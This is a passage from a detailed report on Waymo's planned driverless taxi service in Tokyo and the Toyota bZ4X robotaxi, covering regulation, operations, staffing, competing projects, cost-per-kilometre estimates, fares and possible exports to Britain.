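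Waymo has much more driverless experience than the operators of these buses, so the operators' difficulties are weak evidence about its software. They are better evidence about the authorities, which have little practice in judging a service of this size. Tokyo's commission has approved a driverless bus service in Ōta ward but has never assessed a fleet of taxis that choose their own routes.

### What the bZ4X still needs

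Waymo's Jaguars will probably go through the permit process first. If they get a permit, it will be easier to get one for the Toyota, because the police will already know the remote site, the staff and the streets.

The Toyota would still need its own vehicle approval and a change to the permit. An operator can replace one listed car with another of the same model by notifying the commission beforehand. Adding a new model or enlarging the fleet changes the operating plan, so Waymo and its partners would need new permission to do either with the bZ4X, although they could ask for many cars at once. If the bZ4X started outside Tokyo, another commission would have to consider the plan from the beginning.

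Vehicle approval is the most likely cause of delay, because the permit application cannot be complete without it and the safety evidence has to come from a car that has not yet begun tests in Japan. If the process takes 11 months, as it did before, Toyota and Waymo would have to apply by the end of January 2027 to carry passengers without a driver that December. Even if the authorities now work much faster, the car needs a few months of testing first. A driverless bZ4X in 2027 is possible, but only if almost nothing goes wrong. The taxi licence is less likely to cause delay if Nihon Kotsu or another established company takes part, though the ministry may need time to approve the outsourcing.

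Politics could help or hinder approval. The July roadmap warns that foreign control of self-driving technology could expose Japan to cyberattacks and let important data leave the country. It also lists the Toyota-Waymo partnership among several that should bring the technology to market sooner. Building the car in Aichi may reassure officials about the hardware, but it does not settle who controls the software or where its recordings are sent.

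Some of this will be public. Regional transport bureaus have announced past approvals of Level 4 vehicles, and the government's roadmaps list the places that have received permits. The public may see only a summary of the operating plans, because they contain staffing and security details. Recalls are public in Japan, as they are in the United States.

The simplest way to tell whether a car is driving under the permit is to look for the words 自動運行中 ("automated operation in progress") on its front and back. The car must show them on a display that turns on and off with the automated driving system, not on a permanent sticker. A bZ4X with Waymo's sensors and no such display is either being driven by a person or still being tested with one at the wheel.

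## Running the Tokyo service, and its rivals

Waymo will probably need a permit for another driverless taxi service before it needs one for Toyota's car. On 14 September 2026, Waymo, the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO announced that they had "officially agreed to prepare" for a commercial driverless service in Tokyo in 2027. Toyota and Waymo presented the bZ4X about six weeks later. The September announcement gives details missing from the Toyota and Waymo release, such as who will run the cars and how passengers will book them.

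### The September agreement

Passengers will be able to book through the GO app or Waymo's own app at any hour. The companies have not said how many cars they will start with, but they will expand the fleet to around 100 in what Waymo calls "key Tokyo neighborhoods". The 2027 date depends on national and local approval, and on the companies finishing validating both Waymo's technology and their joint operations, so the depot, support staff and roadside crews have to be ready as well as the car.

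GO's president, Hiroshi Nakajima (not Toyota's Hiroki Nakajima), said users would be able to hail conventional taxis and Waymo cars in the same app, and that the companies were launching "a full commercial service". That suggests passengers will pay from the start. *自動運転タクシーが2027年いよいよ東京を走る* (石井, 2026) reports that fares will be the same as now. The bZ4X release contains neither promise.

One hundred cars is a small fleet for Tokyo. Waymo's American cars each average about 16 rides a day, based on half a million weekly rides and the 4,488 vehicles it had in November. At that rate, 100 cars would provide 1,600 rides a day. The taxi district that covers central Tokyo has well over 30,000 taxis, so about one in 300 would be a robotaxi.

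环球网 gives the clearest account of who does what. GO designs the overall service and deals with local taxi operators. Waymo supplies the self-driving technology, the supporting infrastructure and the fleet management system. Nihon Kotsu runs the daily operation, maintains the cars and the depot, and helps passengers.

GO's chairman, Ichiro Kawanabe, is also a director of Nihon Kotsu. But GO finds passengers for many of Nihon Kotsu's competitors too, and it will have to decide which ride requests to send to robotaxis. If Waymo's cars got most of the long, expensive trips, those competitors would have good reason to complain. The companies have not explained how GO will choose.

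### Which car will carry the first passengers

The September announcement doesn't specify a car, and the October one doesn't mention GO or Nihon Kotsu, so the service could open with Jaguar I-Paces, bZ4Xs, both, or another Waymo vehicle.

The Tokyo road tests have used only the Jaguar I-Pace, so the validation that the three companies described in September as "ongoing" must be based on that model. Waymo also has enough I-Paces, since a Tokyo fleet of 100 would be less than 3% of those in service in August. InsideEVs reported around the start of 2026 that about 1,000 more were still on order. These were presumably finished vehicles waiting for Waymo's hardware.

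The March 2026 remarks by Waymo's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, also indicate that Jaguars will come first. He suggested that a Tokyo launch could be ready within a few months. Waymo and Toyota were then still exploring what they could develop, so he could hardly have meant a launch with a Toyota. Road to Autonomy, the newsletter that reported his remarks, also expects Jaguars first, but that is its own forecast.

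There is some evidence for the bZ4X too. Both projects are planned for Japan in the same year, and Toyota's Japanese release describes the car as one for Waymo's self-driving taxis. Toyota also invested about 7.5 billion yen in 2018 in JapanTaxi, which later became part of GO. But in the release Toyota promises only tests in 2027, and the companies would probably have mentioned it if they had chosen the bZ4X to open the service Waymo had announced six weeks earlier.

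The English release uses the word "expansion", which would fit a service that opens with Jaguars and adds Toyotas later. The Japanese version has no equivalent, so "expansion" may just be imprecise wording.

Waymo could also send some of its many unused Ojais to Tokyo. It has not announced any Ojai tests there, and the car would need its own Japanese vehicle approval, so it would be an odd choice for a 2027 opening.

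Most likely, Jaguars will carry the first passengers while bZ4Xs go through supervised tests, and the Toyotas will join in 2028 or later. Both could be carrying passengers by the end of 2027 if the Toyota's tests and approval go unusually well. If the service opened with Toyotas alone, the most likely reason would be that the Jaguars had fallen badly behind schedule.

### One ride

The companies have published only the broad division of work. The middle column of this table is also based on Japanese law and how Waymo operates in the United States, so some entries are inferences.

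| Step | Who is probably responsible | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | GO or Waymo, depending on the app | The nearest car is short of charge or stuck in traffic |
| Pickup point | Waymo, within a service designed by GO | The car has nowhere legal to stop, or waits on the wrong side of the road |
| Doors and boarding | Waymo, with Nihon Kotsu's support staff | Someone leaves a door open |
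| Blocked street | Waymo's remote assistance | Staff answer too slowly or misread the scene |
| Crash or breakdown | The permit holder's supervisor, with a Nihon Kotsu crew at the scene | The crew gets stuck in the traffic jam that the car has caused |
| Charging, cleaning and repairs | Nihon Kotsu, with Waymo's fleet system | Too many cars return at once |

GO and Waymo's app both book cars from the same fleet, so a single system has to assign them. Otherwise, a woman leaving a Shinjuku office after the last train could book a ride to Kōtō on GO and be promised the same car as somebody nearby who is booking through Waymo's app at the same time.

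Suppose a passenger requests a car while standing at a junction. The law forbids the car to stop there, so the app asks her to walk 60 metres. Tall buildings block and reflect satellite signals, so her phone may place her across the street. A human driver would look for someone waving, or call her. Waymo's American cars display the passenger's initials on the roof, which helps her find the right one when several identical white cars are waiting outside the same station.

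The I-Pace has no automatic doors, so she next has to unlock it with her phone and pull the handle. A bigger problem is that the car is stranded if she leaves the door open at the end of the ride. In Atlanta, Waymo has paid DoorDash delivery workers to shut the doors of stranded cars. Japanese passengers may forget to close the door more often than Americans, because they are used to the driver doing it. The bZ4X's automatic doors should solve this, but they could close on a bag or open into the path of a cyclist, so Toyota has to make sure that the sensors around the doors detect both.

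On the way, the car reaches a street where workers have dug up the road and a guard is waving an illuminated baton. If the software can't reliably interpret the signal, it sends pictures and a question to remote assistance. A staff member may confirm that the street is closed or suggest a route around it. The software can still reject a route it rates as unsafe.

Waymo told American senators in February 2026 that it had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. It had between 2,500 and 3,000 cars, so each person covered about 35 to 45. At that ratio, two or three people could advise the whole Tokyo fleet. But they would need to understand Japanese signs and guards' signals, and passengers who called for help would expect someone who spoke Japanese.

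A staffing ratio that works on an ordinary night can fail when many cars need help at once. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars could handle dark traffic lights but sometimes sent staff requests for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that staff were late to respond. To prevent this in Tokyo, Waymo could let the software make more of these decisions without staff, or have extra staff on call for typhoons and earthquakes.

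In the spring of 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped across Wuhan and caused crashes. Baidu blamed "system malfunctions", which Road to Autonomy pointed out could mean almost anything. If the fault was in a system that the whole fleet relied on, more staff would not have helped. If all 100 Tokyo cars stopped like this, Nihon Kotsu would need enough crews to move them by hand. Ten two-person crews, each taking 30 minutes to reach and move a car, would need five hours to clear the streets.

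Suppose a van hits the car near Kōtō. The car stops, and remote staff speak to the passenger through the cabin speakers. The supervisor calls an ambulance and the police, while a Nihon Kotsu crew drives to the scene. The crew may have to put out warning signs, help the passenger into another taxi and show police how to make the car safe. If the passenger is unconscious, nobody in the car can tell the remote staff where she is hurt, so the staff have to rely on the cabin cameras until someone arrives.

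Breakdowns are less dangerous than crashes but probably more common. A flat tyre, a dirty lidar or a failed backup brake can end a ride. At best, the car stops somewhere sensible and GO sends a replacement without charging the passenger twice. GO has an advantage here because it can send an ordinary taxi if no robotaxi is free.

### One car's day

A 24-hour service still takes cars off the road for part of the day. Waymo's example of a Tokyo ride is a late-night trip after the subways close, so the cars should be out then. They should also be out for the morning and evening peaks, which leaves roughly 3 to 6 a.m. and mid-afternoon for depot work.

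For a rough charging estimate, assume that a bZ4X drives 200 km a day, uses a third more energy per kilometre in city traffic than its official range implies, and runs its computer and sensors for 20 hours at one kilowatt:

- Driving takes about 39 kWh.
- The computer and sensors take 20 kWh.
- The total is 59 kWh, or about 79% of the production car's 74.7 kWh battery.

A single charge would be just enough for an average day, but not for a busy or very hot one, so each car would probably also need a short afternoon charge. If all 100 cars recharged fully between 3 and 6 a.m., they would draw almost 2 megawatts on average. At the charging speed Toyota gives for the bZ4X Touring, this would require at least 18 fast chargers running without a break. Nihon Kotsu could use fewer chargers by spreading the charging over the night, but more cars would then be off the road when other taxis are scarce.

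Staff have to plug in each robotaxi, wipe the seats and check for lost belongings. Taxi drivers do much of this between passengers. In a robotaxi, a mess can remain from one ride to the next unless a passenger reports it or staff notice it on the cabin camera. Once someone does, the car has to return to the depot in the middle of a shift.

The sensors also need cleaning. The Ojai's have heaters, small wipers and washer fluid, according to InsideEVs, so depot staff have to refill the fluid and replace worn wipers. They also need to check the tyres, brakes and sensor alignment before a car goes out again. Without a driver who might notice the steering pulling slightly to one side during the day, the software or the next inspection has to catch it.

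Cars also have to drive between the depot and the busy areas. If a car returns to the depot twice a day for charging and cleaning, and each round trip is 10 km, these trips make up a tenth of the 200 km it drives a day. Several small depots would shorten the trips, but parking space in central Tokyo is hard to find.

### The driver shortage

The national taxi federation counted about 292,000 drivers at taxi companies in March 2019 and about 232,000 four years later, a fall of roughly a fifth. Many older drivers left during the pandemic and did not return. The average driver is close to 60, and stricter overtime limits since April 2024 have reduced the hours each driver can work.

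*Tokyo is set to become the first Japanese city with self-driving taxis* (Teeling, 2026) presents the robotaxi service as a response to this shortage. The companies are more careful. Nihon Kotsu's president, Yasuharu Wakabayashi, said in September that the service would help with "future driver shortages" while coexisting with human-driven taxis. Tokyo's taxi companies have found it easier to recruit drivers since fares rose in late 2022. The worst shortages are in small towns, where Waymo has no plans.

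The first service would make up for very few of the 60,000 drivers that Japan lost. Many Tokyo taxi drivers work about 12 very long shifts a month, so a taxi on the road every day and night needs about two and a half drivers. At that rate, 100 robotaxis would do the work of about 250 drivers, or 0.4% of the number lost.

The real saving would be smaller, because the robotaxis need staff of their own. Keeping one desk occupied around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sick leave. If each supervisor watched three cars, as at Eiheiji, 100 cars would need 34 desks and 170 people, which would use up most of the saving even without counting cleaners. With 20 cars per supervisor, 25 people would be enough. Whether robotaxis help with the shortage will therefore depend largely on how many cars the police allow each supervisor to watch. During testing, robotaxis make the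 shortage slightly worse, because Nihon Kotsu has to take trained drivers off ordinary taxi work to sit in the test cars.

Taxi companies have less to fear from robotaxis in Japan than in the United States. An American robotaxi company can compete with taxis directly, but in Japan a robotaxi service needs a company with a taxi licence, and Nihon Kotsu already has one. The taxi industry has protected its position before. When Japan began to let private drivers carry paying passengers in April 2024, the government put taxi companies in charge of them instead of opening the market to apps such as Uber. Smaller companies are in a weaker position than Nihon Kotsu, since they may depend on GO for passengers and have nothing to offer Waymo.

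The robotaxis would probably affect drivers' pay first. Tokyo taxi drivers usually earn a share of their fares, and the robotaxis will start in the busy central districts, where the best fares are. A hundred cars would take too few of these fares for most drivers to notice, but several thousand could make the job less attractive and worsen the driver shortage outside the robotaxi area. Some drivers could move to depots, roadside crews or remote supervision. These jobs would suit older drivers who no longer want to drive through the night, although remote supervision also requires night staff.

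### Competing projects

Nissan, Uber and the British software company Wayve have the plan most like Waymo's. In March 2026 they announced a pilot in Tokyo for late that year. Passengers would book Nissan Leafs through Uber, and a trained operator would be in the car at first. Wayve trains its software on driving from many countries and does not rely on detailed maps. If this approach works, Wayve should be able to enter new districts faster than Waymo. But Wayve has no record comparable to the hundreds of millions of kilometres Waymo's cars have driven with nobody at the wheel.

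Nissan has a separate project in Yokohama, where it has carried members of the public in self-driving Serena minivans with safety staff on board. It wants to start services in fiscal 2027.

Tier IV and the transport start-up Newmo agreed in July 2025 to work together on commercial robotaxis. Automotive World's *TIER IV and Newmo partner on made-in-Japan robotaxi service* emphasises domestic technology and regions with ageing populations. The system is based on Autoware, open-source software that other companies can inspect and adapt, according to Payne (2025) in *TIER IV, Newmo made-in-Japan robotaxis*. Open code could appeal to officials who worry about foreign control, but it doesn't give Tier IV the driverless experience it would need for an ordinary city taxi. Newmo owns taxi companies in the Osaka area, so it has drivers, licences and customers.

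| Project | Car | Software | Operator or app | Latest known stage | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Nihon Kotsu and GO | I-Pace in tests; launch car not named | Waymo Driver | Nihon Kotsu, with the GO and Waymo apps | Supervised tests in September 2026 | Driverless rides in 2027 |
| Toyota and Waymo | bZ4X | Waymo Driver | Waymo's ride-hailing service | Car shown in October 2026 | Tests in 2027 |
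| Nissan, Uber and Wayve | Leaf | Wayve | Uber's app | Pilot announced in March 2026 | Pilot with an operator on board in late 2026 |
| Nissan in Yokohama | Serena | Nissan's own system | Nissan and local partners | Public trials with safety staff | Services in fiscal 2027 |
| Tier IV and Newmo | Not established | Autoware | Newmo | Partnership agreed in July 2025 | Not established |

The table leaves out Nuro's tests in Tokyo because Nuro has not announced a taxi service there. It also leaves out May Mobility's project in Japan with Toyota's e-Palette shuttle, which Automotive News Europe reported in 2025.

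Honda's experience is a reason to be cautious about these dates. It planned to open a driverless ride-hailing service in Japan in early 2026 with Cruise, the robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. In December 2024 General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis, and Honda had to reconsider its plan because it depended on Cruise's software. Toyota and Nihon Kotsu are taking the same kind of risk with Waymo, although Waymo's business is much larger than Cruise's ever was.

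### Would it be Japan's first?

At the March briefing, Kawanabe looked forward to "Japan's first autonomous taxi service", according to Waymo. By a loose definition, Japan already had one in 2018, when the robotics company ZMP and the taxi company Hinomaru Kotsu carried paying passengers between two fixed points in central Tokyo in a self-driving minivan. That service had a driver at the wheel and ran for only about two weeks.

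Eiheiji's carts and Matsuyama's bus have already carried paying passengers at Level 4, so 石井's description of the Tokyo service as the first attempt to commercialize Level 4 in Japan is too broad.

News On Japan's version, "Japan's first commercial fully driverless taxi service", is the most defensible. None of the rivals in the table has announced an earlier date for rides with nobody at the wheel. The claim would still hold if the Nissan pilot carried passengers before Waymo, as long as its operator stayed in the car. If Wayve removed the operator during 2027, the two services could open close together, and the order might depend on which police or transport office finished its paperwork first.

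Nissan is the main threat to Toyota's narrower claim to be first, which covers only mass-produced cars made in Japan, because Nissan builds the Leaf in Tochigi, north of Tokyo. A driverless Leaf service could start before the bZ4X service and make that claim false, even if Waymo's Jaguars had carried passengers before either.

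## What a robotaxi costs and must earn

Toyota and Waymo have not published the price of the bZ4X robotaxi or the terms of their agreement. A rough estimate is still possible because analysts have priced Waymo's other vehicles and the Japanese government regulates Tokyo's taxi fares. Conversions assume 150 yen to the dollar.

### The price of the car

Morgan Stanley estimated the Ojai's cost at about $125,000, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*, published around the time the first selected riders used the vehicle. A March post by Gary Black Tracker (2026) on an investors' site put the cost at $75,000. The post is a weaker source, but it breaks the total down by part.

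| Item | Estimate | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Ojai | About $125,000 | Morgan Stanley, in The Next Web, about May 2026 |
| Complete Ojai | $75,000 | Gary Black Tracker, March 2026 |
| Complete Jaguar I-Pace | About $200,000 | Morgan Stanley, in The Next Web, about May 2026 |
| Ojai before Waymo's hardware | $38,000 to $40,000 | Both |
| I-Pace before Waymo's hardware | $75,000 | Both |
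| Sixth-generation hardware | Under $20,000 | Waymo, in New Mobility News, February 2026 |

The parts don't add up to Morgan Stanley's total. A $38,000 vehicle with $20,000 of hardware comes to $58,000, and the American tariff adds $10,000 to $20,000, according to The Next Web. Installation and shipping might cost $10,000 more, but that still leaves at least $37,000 unexplained. Morgan Stanley may have included part of the Arizona plant's cost or assumed more expensive hardware.

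The hardware cost is also uncertain. New Mobility News reports that it has already fallen below $20,000, but Electrek describes that figure as a target.

Toyota sells the ordinary bZ4X in Japan for roughly 5 to 6 million yen. Waymo's hardware would add as much as 3 million yen at the target price. Toyota also has to add backup systems and automatic doors, and install and calibrate everything. A total of 10 million yen ($67,000) would be very good, and 15 million ($100,000) seems a more cautious assumption. The first test cars will probably cost much more, because the engineering costs are spread over only a few vehicles.

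### Waymo's revenue, losses and funding

Alphabet does not publish separate accounts for Waymo, which is part of its Other Bets division. Hong reported that the division had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. At its current rate, Waymo gives about 6.5 million rides a quarter, so the division lost about $315 per ride. That figure overstates Waymo's loss per ride, since Other Bets includes other businesses and much of the money presumably went to research and new cities.

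Other Bets' revenue grew only 8% in the year, while Waymo's rides grew far faster. Either another business in the division shrank, or Waymo earned less per ride. The Next Web puts Waymo's own revenue at an estimated $350 million a year. At half a million rides a week, that would be about $13 a ride. This seems low for an American taxi trip, so the estimate may date from when Waymo was smaller.

Investors have covered Waymo's losses so far. Alphabet supplied about $13 billion of the $16 billion that Waymo raised in February 2026. Hong gives the valuation as $126 billion and The Next Web as $110 billion. Both can be right if the higher figure includes the $16 billion raised and the lower one doesn't.

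In October Waymo took on its first debt, borrowing $5 billion from lenders led by Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street. Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, cites a Bloomberg report that the interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. That margin alone costs $263 million a year, or three-quarters of Waymo's estimated revenue. Lenders who charge this much evidently see a real risk, though they also lent more than the roughly $3 billion Waymo first sought.

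Waymo plans to spend some of the loan on vehicles. It wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, up from about 4,000 in October, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Another 16,000 cars would cost $1.2 billion at the lower Ojai estimate and $2 billion at the higher one, so the loan is large enough. The timetable is harder to believe, because Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026), but had only 4,488 in November.

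### The cost of a paid kilometre

A robotaxi earns money only when it has a passenger, so the useful measure is the cost of the car for each kilometre that somebody pays for:

*Vehicle cost per paid kilometre = price ÷ (years of service × 365 × kilometres a day × paid share)*

The paid share is the part of the daily distance that the car drives with a paying passenger. Suppose the car costs 15 million yen, lasts five years and drives 200 km a day with a paid share of 50%. It drives 182,500 paid kilometres over its life, so its purchase price works out to about 82 yen per paid kilometre. If the car costs 10 million yen, that figure falls to about 55 yen.

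The next table adds the running costs for a fleet of 100. Every figure is an assumption except those that follow from the earlier estimates of charging and staffing. Each staff member costs 6 million yen a year, and every round-the-clock job again needs five people.

| Cost | Assumption | Yen per paid km |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 15 million yen over five years | 82 |
| Charging | 59 kWh a day at 25 yen | 15 |
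| Cleaning | One hour of work a day at 2,000 yen | 20 |
| Repairs and tyres | 10 yen for every kilometre driven | 20 |
| Depot and chargers | 60,000 yen a month | 20 |
| Insurance | 300,000 yen a year | 8 |
| Legal supervisors | One for every 20 cars, 25 people in all | 41 |
| Remote assistance and passenger support | Three desks, 15 people | 25 |
| Roadside crews | Three crews of two, 30 people | 49 |
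| **Total** | | **280** |

The car accounts for less than a third of the total cost. The 70 people who supervise, advise and rescue the fleet cost 115 yen per paid kilometre, considerably more than the car does.

### Tokyo's fares and the driver's share

Income is easier to calculate because taxi fares in Tokyo are regulated. Since 20 April 2026, an ordinary taxi in central Tokyo has charged up to 500 yen for the first kilometre and 100 yen for each further 232 metres, according to the national taxi federation's *Taxi Today in Japan 2026*. In slow traffic the meter also adds 100 yen for every 85 seconds.

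If the car makes 16 trips a day, Waymo's American average, and drives 100 paid kilometres, the average trip is 6.25 km. The fare for that trip is 2,800 yen, or 448 yen per kilometre, excluding any charge for slow traffic. After 10% consumption tax, the companies keep about 407 yen per kilometre. Each car would bring in 40,700 yen ($271) a day, nearly five times Pony.ai's record day in Shenzhen, which is one good reason for Waymo to start in an expensive city.

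The companies could hardly attract passengers with lower prices. The transport ministry sets a narrow range of fares, and each taxi company chooses one within it. At the lowest fare published by the ministry's Kantō bureau (2026), the same trip would cost 2,680 yen, only 4% less. The federation notes that a company may not give discounts to some customers as it pleases, although it can offer approved ones, such as 10% off the part of a fare above 9,000 yen.

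Regulation protects a robotaxi's income as well as limiting it. Taxi fares have to cover reasonable costs plus a reasonable profit, and most of those costs are wages. A company without drivers can charge the same fares without paying drivers' wages, so it benefits when fares go up. Fares rose by an average of 14.24% in November 2022, and *Tokyo Taxi Fares to Rise by 10 Pct from Late April* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported another increase of 10.14% this spring.

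This could become a political problem. Japan's Consumer Commission (2026) accepted the ministry's calculation but described the latest fare rise as a repeated burden on passengers. The cabinet ministers responsible for prices (2026) approved the rise partly to improve drivers' working conditions, and promised to monitor whether the money reached drivers' wages. Nobody is likely to object while there are only 100 robotaxis. But if there were several thousand, passengers could reasonably ask why their fares cover a driver's wages when the car has no driver, and the ministry might lower the fare band.

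Drivers' commission varies between companies. If a driver costs the company 60% of the fare after tax, including social insurance, that is 244 yen per paid kilometre, about three times the cost of the robotaxi. But the robotaxi needs other staff, and it replaces a much cheaper car.

| Yen per paid km | Robotaxi | Ordinary taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Fare after tax | 407 | 407 |
| Driver | 0 | 244 |
| Remote and roadside staff | 115 | 0 |
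| Vehicle (15 million and 3.5 million yen) | 82 | 19 |
| Charging or fuel, cleaning, repairs, depot and insurance | 83 | 63 |
| Booking app, at an assumed 10% | 41 | 41 |
| **Left over** | **86** | **40** |

The ordinary taxi has no separate cleaning cost because the driver cleans the car. As a simplification, the other running costs are the same in both columns.

On these assumptions, Nihon Kotsu could pay Waymo up to 46 yen per paid kilometre, or about 1.7 million yen ($11,000) a year for each car, before a taxi with a driver would be more profitable. If it has taxis parked for lack of drivers, it could pay up to 86 yen, because those taxis earn nothing. The driver shortage may therefore do more to make Waymo's price acceptable than any saving on wages.

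Either way, the sums are tiny for Waymo. Even if it received the whole 86 yen, 100 cars would bring in about $2.1 million a year. Alphabet's Other Bets segment, which includes Waymo, loses that much in a little over two hours. Waymo must be opening in Tokyo with a much larger fleet in mind.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows the total cost per paid kilometre when one assumption changes at a time, excluding the booking app and any payment to Waymo. The basic example costs 280 yen, and the fare after tax is 407 yen.

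| Assumption | Basic example | Better case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars per supervisor | 20 | 50 cars: 255 yen | 3 cars: 518 yen |
| Paid share | 50% | 65%: 215 yen | 35%: 400 yen |
| Distance a day | 200 km | 250 km: 230 yen | 150 km: 363 yen |
| Years of service | 5 | 8 years: 249 yen | 3 years: 335 yen |
| Price of the car | 15 million yen | 10 million yen: 253 yen | 20 million yen: 307 yen |

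The cost of supervision alone can make the service lose money. If each supervisor watched only three cars, as at Eiheiji, supervisors would cost 279 yen per paid kilometre, more than the driver costs in an ordinary taxi. Fares would not cover the running costs until each supervisor watched about five cars. Increasing the number beyond 20 would save little more.

Once supervision reaches that level, the paid share matters most. Cutting the car's price from 15 to 10 million yen saves 27 yen per paid kilometre. Waymo could save the same amount by raising the paid share from 50% to about 55%. Better dispatching, or a depot closer to where people want taxis, could therefore save as much as any cost cut Toyota makes at Takaoka.

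### Will more cars make it pay?

The optimistic argument is that the car could cost less, because Toyota can install the hardware where it builds the bZ4X and Waymo can spread the cost of designing its sensors and chips over many more vehicles. Electrek argues that hardware below $20,000 puts sustainable earnings per ride within Waymo's reach. It also thinks tens of thousands of vehicles a year look realistic, given Hyundai's plan to supply 50,000 cars and the $16 billion.

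A larger fleet also needs fewer staff per car. A fleet of 100 cars needs three roadside crews, but 1,000 cars in the same districts might need only ten. If the car also cost 10 million yen and passengers paid for 60% of its distance, the total would fall from 280 yen to about 180. After the app's commission, each car would earn around 8.2 million yen ($55,000) a year for Waymo and Nihon Kotsu to share.

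This is a healthy business for one city, but Waymo also has to pay its engineers. Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes Waymo, is losing money at a rate of $8.2 billion a year. Covering that loss would take about 150,000 extra cars as profitable as these, even if Waymo kept all the profit. Other companies in the segment account for some of the loss, and Waymo could cut its research spending, but 150,000 is far more than the 20,000 cars it hopes to have by the end of 2027.

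Sceptics mostly point to costs that a factory can't reduce. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, points out that a bigger fleet needs more remote staff as well as more cars. Remote assistance grows almost in proportion to the fleet unless the software needs help less often. Cleaning work grows in the same way, although Electrek reports that Waymo made the Ojai's interior easier to clean. The bZ4X began as a family car and may take longer to clean.

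Idle hours are harder to avoid because people want taxis at the same times. A Waymo car makes 16 trips a day of perhaps 20 minutes each, so it carries passengers for little more than five hours. A fleet large enough for a rainy Friday evening will have many spare cars on Tuesday morning. Adding cars can make this worse, since the first 100 can stay in the busiest districts but the next 1,000 will have to serve quieter ones.

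Waymo is trying to make demand steadier in the United States. In June it started a $29.99 monthly subscription in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Subscribers get priority when booking, free cancellations and a 10% credit on rides (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). A rider has to spend about $300 a month for the credit alone to repay the fee, so the offer is for people who already use Waymo several times a week. Japan's restrictions on discounts could make the subscription difficult to copy there.

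Replacing the sensors and computers is a smaller worry, as long as Waymo can keep the car. One replacement set at $20,000 would add about 16 yen per paid kilometre. But if Waymo stopped supporting the old hardware and retired the car after three years, the vehicle cost would rise from 82 to 137 yen. Waymo and Toyota can reduce this risk by designing the mounts and cables now to fit the next generation of hardware.

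It is too early to settle the argument with the American figures, because cheap vehicles are still a small part of Waymo's fleet. *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) reports that only about 300 Ojais were in commercial service in August. The third-quarter loss therefore came from a business that mainly used $200,000 Jaguars. If losses keep growing after several thousand Ojais have been on the road for a year, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

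### What Toyota could gain

Robotaxi sales will hardly matter to Toyota's revenue at first. A hundred robotaxis at 15 million yen each would bring in 1.5 billion yen, about 0.003% of its annual revenue of around 50 trillion yen. Ten thousand would bring in 0.3%. Toyota's profit would depend on how much of the price it paid to Waymo for the hardware, which the companies have not disclosed.

Service income would be steadier. If Toyota's dealers did all the repairs in the example, each car would bring them 730,000 yen a year, probably several times what a private owner spends. Toyota's finance business could also lease the cars to Nihon Kotsu or Waymo. It would earn interest but could be left with used robotaxis that nobody else wanted.

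Toyota could also benefit from data, but it has not announced a right to any. Waymo has little reason to share recordings that could help train a competing system. Toyota could more easily get data about its own parts, such as how a brake or a door motor wears when a car drives 73,000 km a year.

Experience is probably the most valuable thing Toyota can expect from a small fleet. Its engineers will learn how to build backup steering and brakes into an ordinary model, calibrate 23 sensors in a factory and keep the cars running all day. Woven by Toyota similarly described its strength as connecting new technology with the demands of mass production. Toyota could use what its engineers learn in private cars, with or without Waymo's software.

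Private cars could also bring Waymo its largest gain from Toyota. If Toyota paid a hypothetical licence fee of $1,000 a car on a million cars a year, Waymo would receive $1 billion a year without buying, cleaning or parking the cars. The companies have not announced such a licence.

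## Taking the car to the United Kingdom and other markets

Toyota and Waymo plan to deploy the car in the United Kingdom and "other Waymo-serviced markets" in the years after 2027, according to Toyota's English text of the October release. The release has only one sentence about exports, and the companies give no specific dates, numbers or cities. Exports matter more to the plan than that suggests, because a hundred robotaxis in Tokyo would earn very little for either company.

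Britain may not be the first of these markets, because Toyota's Japanese text introduces it with をはじめ, which can mean "starting with" but often just means "including". The companies probably use "Waymo-serviced markets" to mean wherever Waymo operates by the time the cars are ready. Taken literally today, the phrase would cover only American cities, because Waymo has no driverless service anywhere else.

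### Why Britain is the first country named after Japan

Toyota and Waymo haven't explained why they named Britain, but an obvious reason is that cars there have the steering wheel on the right, as in Japan. Waymo has also announced plans for Germany, Spain and Canada, where traffic keeps to the right. A right-hand-drive car from Takaoka could go to London with its pedals, wiring and kerbside doors in the same places. Its headlights would also suit British roads, because they already point away from oncoming drivers in left-hand traffic.

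Many London streets are narrow, like Tokyo's, and parked cars often leave room for only one vehicle to pass. A car that suits Tokyo's backstreets should therefore be a reasonable size for London.

Waymo also already has engineering offices in London and Oxford, and it chose the company Moove to look after its London fleet, according to Waymo (2025). If Waymo's London plans go ahead despite their current delays, Toyota would be sending cars to a place where Waymo had a depot and staff.

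### Where Waymo stands in London

In October 2025, Waymo announced that it would offer paid rides in London in 2026, starting its tests with Jaguar I-Paces and safety drivers (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo says it will expand to Europe next year with London launch*). The test area was to cover 259 square kilometres (newmobility.news, 2025, *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026*), about a sixth of Greater London.

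Waymo's cars were on London's roads before the end of 2025. RAC's *Waymo's self-driving cars now driving in London* describes a picture Waymo posted of one on the Abbey Road zebra crossing. In June 2026, the London Assembly (2026), the elected body that scrutinizes the mayor, wrote that Waymo had begun testing "this year", with a driver at the wheel and no passengers. Waymo may have had people drive the cars by hand in 2025 and started testing the software in 2026.

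The size of the fleet is also unclear. The London Assembly's June document gives 100 cars, but its web page about the same inquiry, *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London*, gives 24. The lower number may be an older count. If 100 is right, Waymo has had about four times as many test cars in London as in Tokyo.

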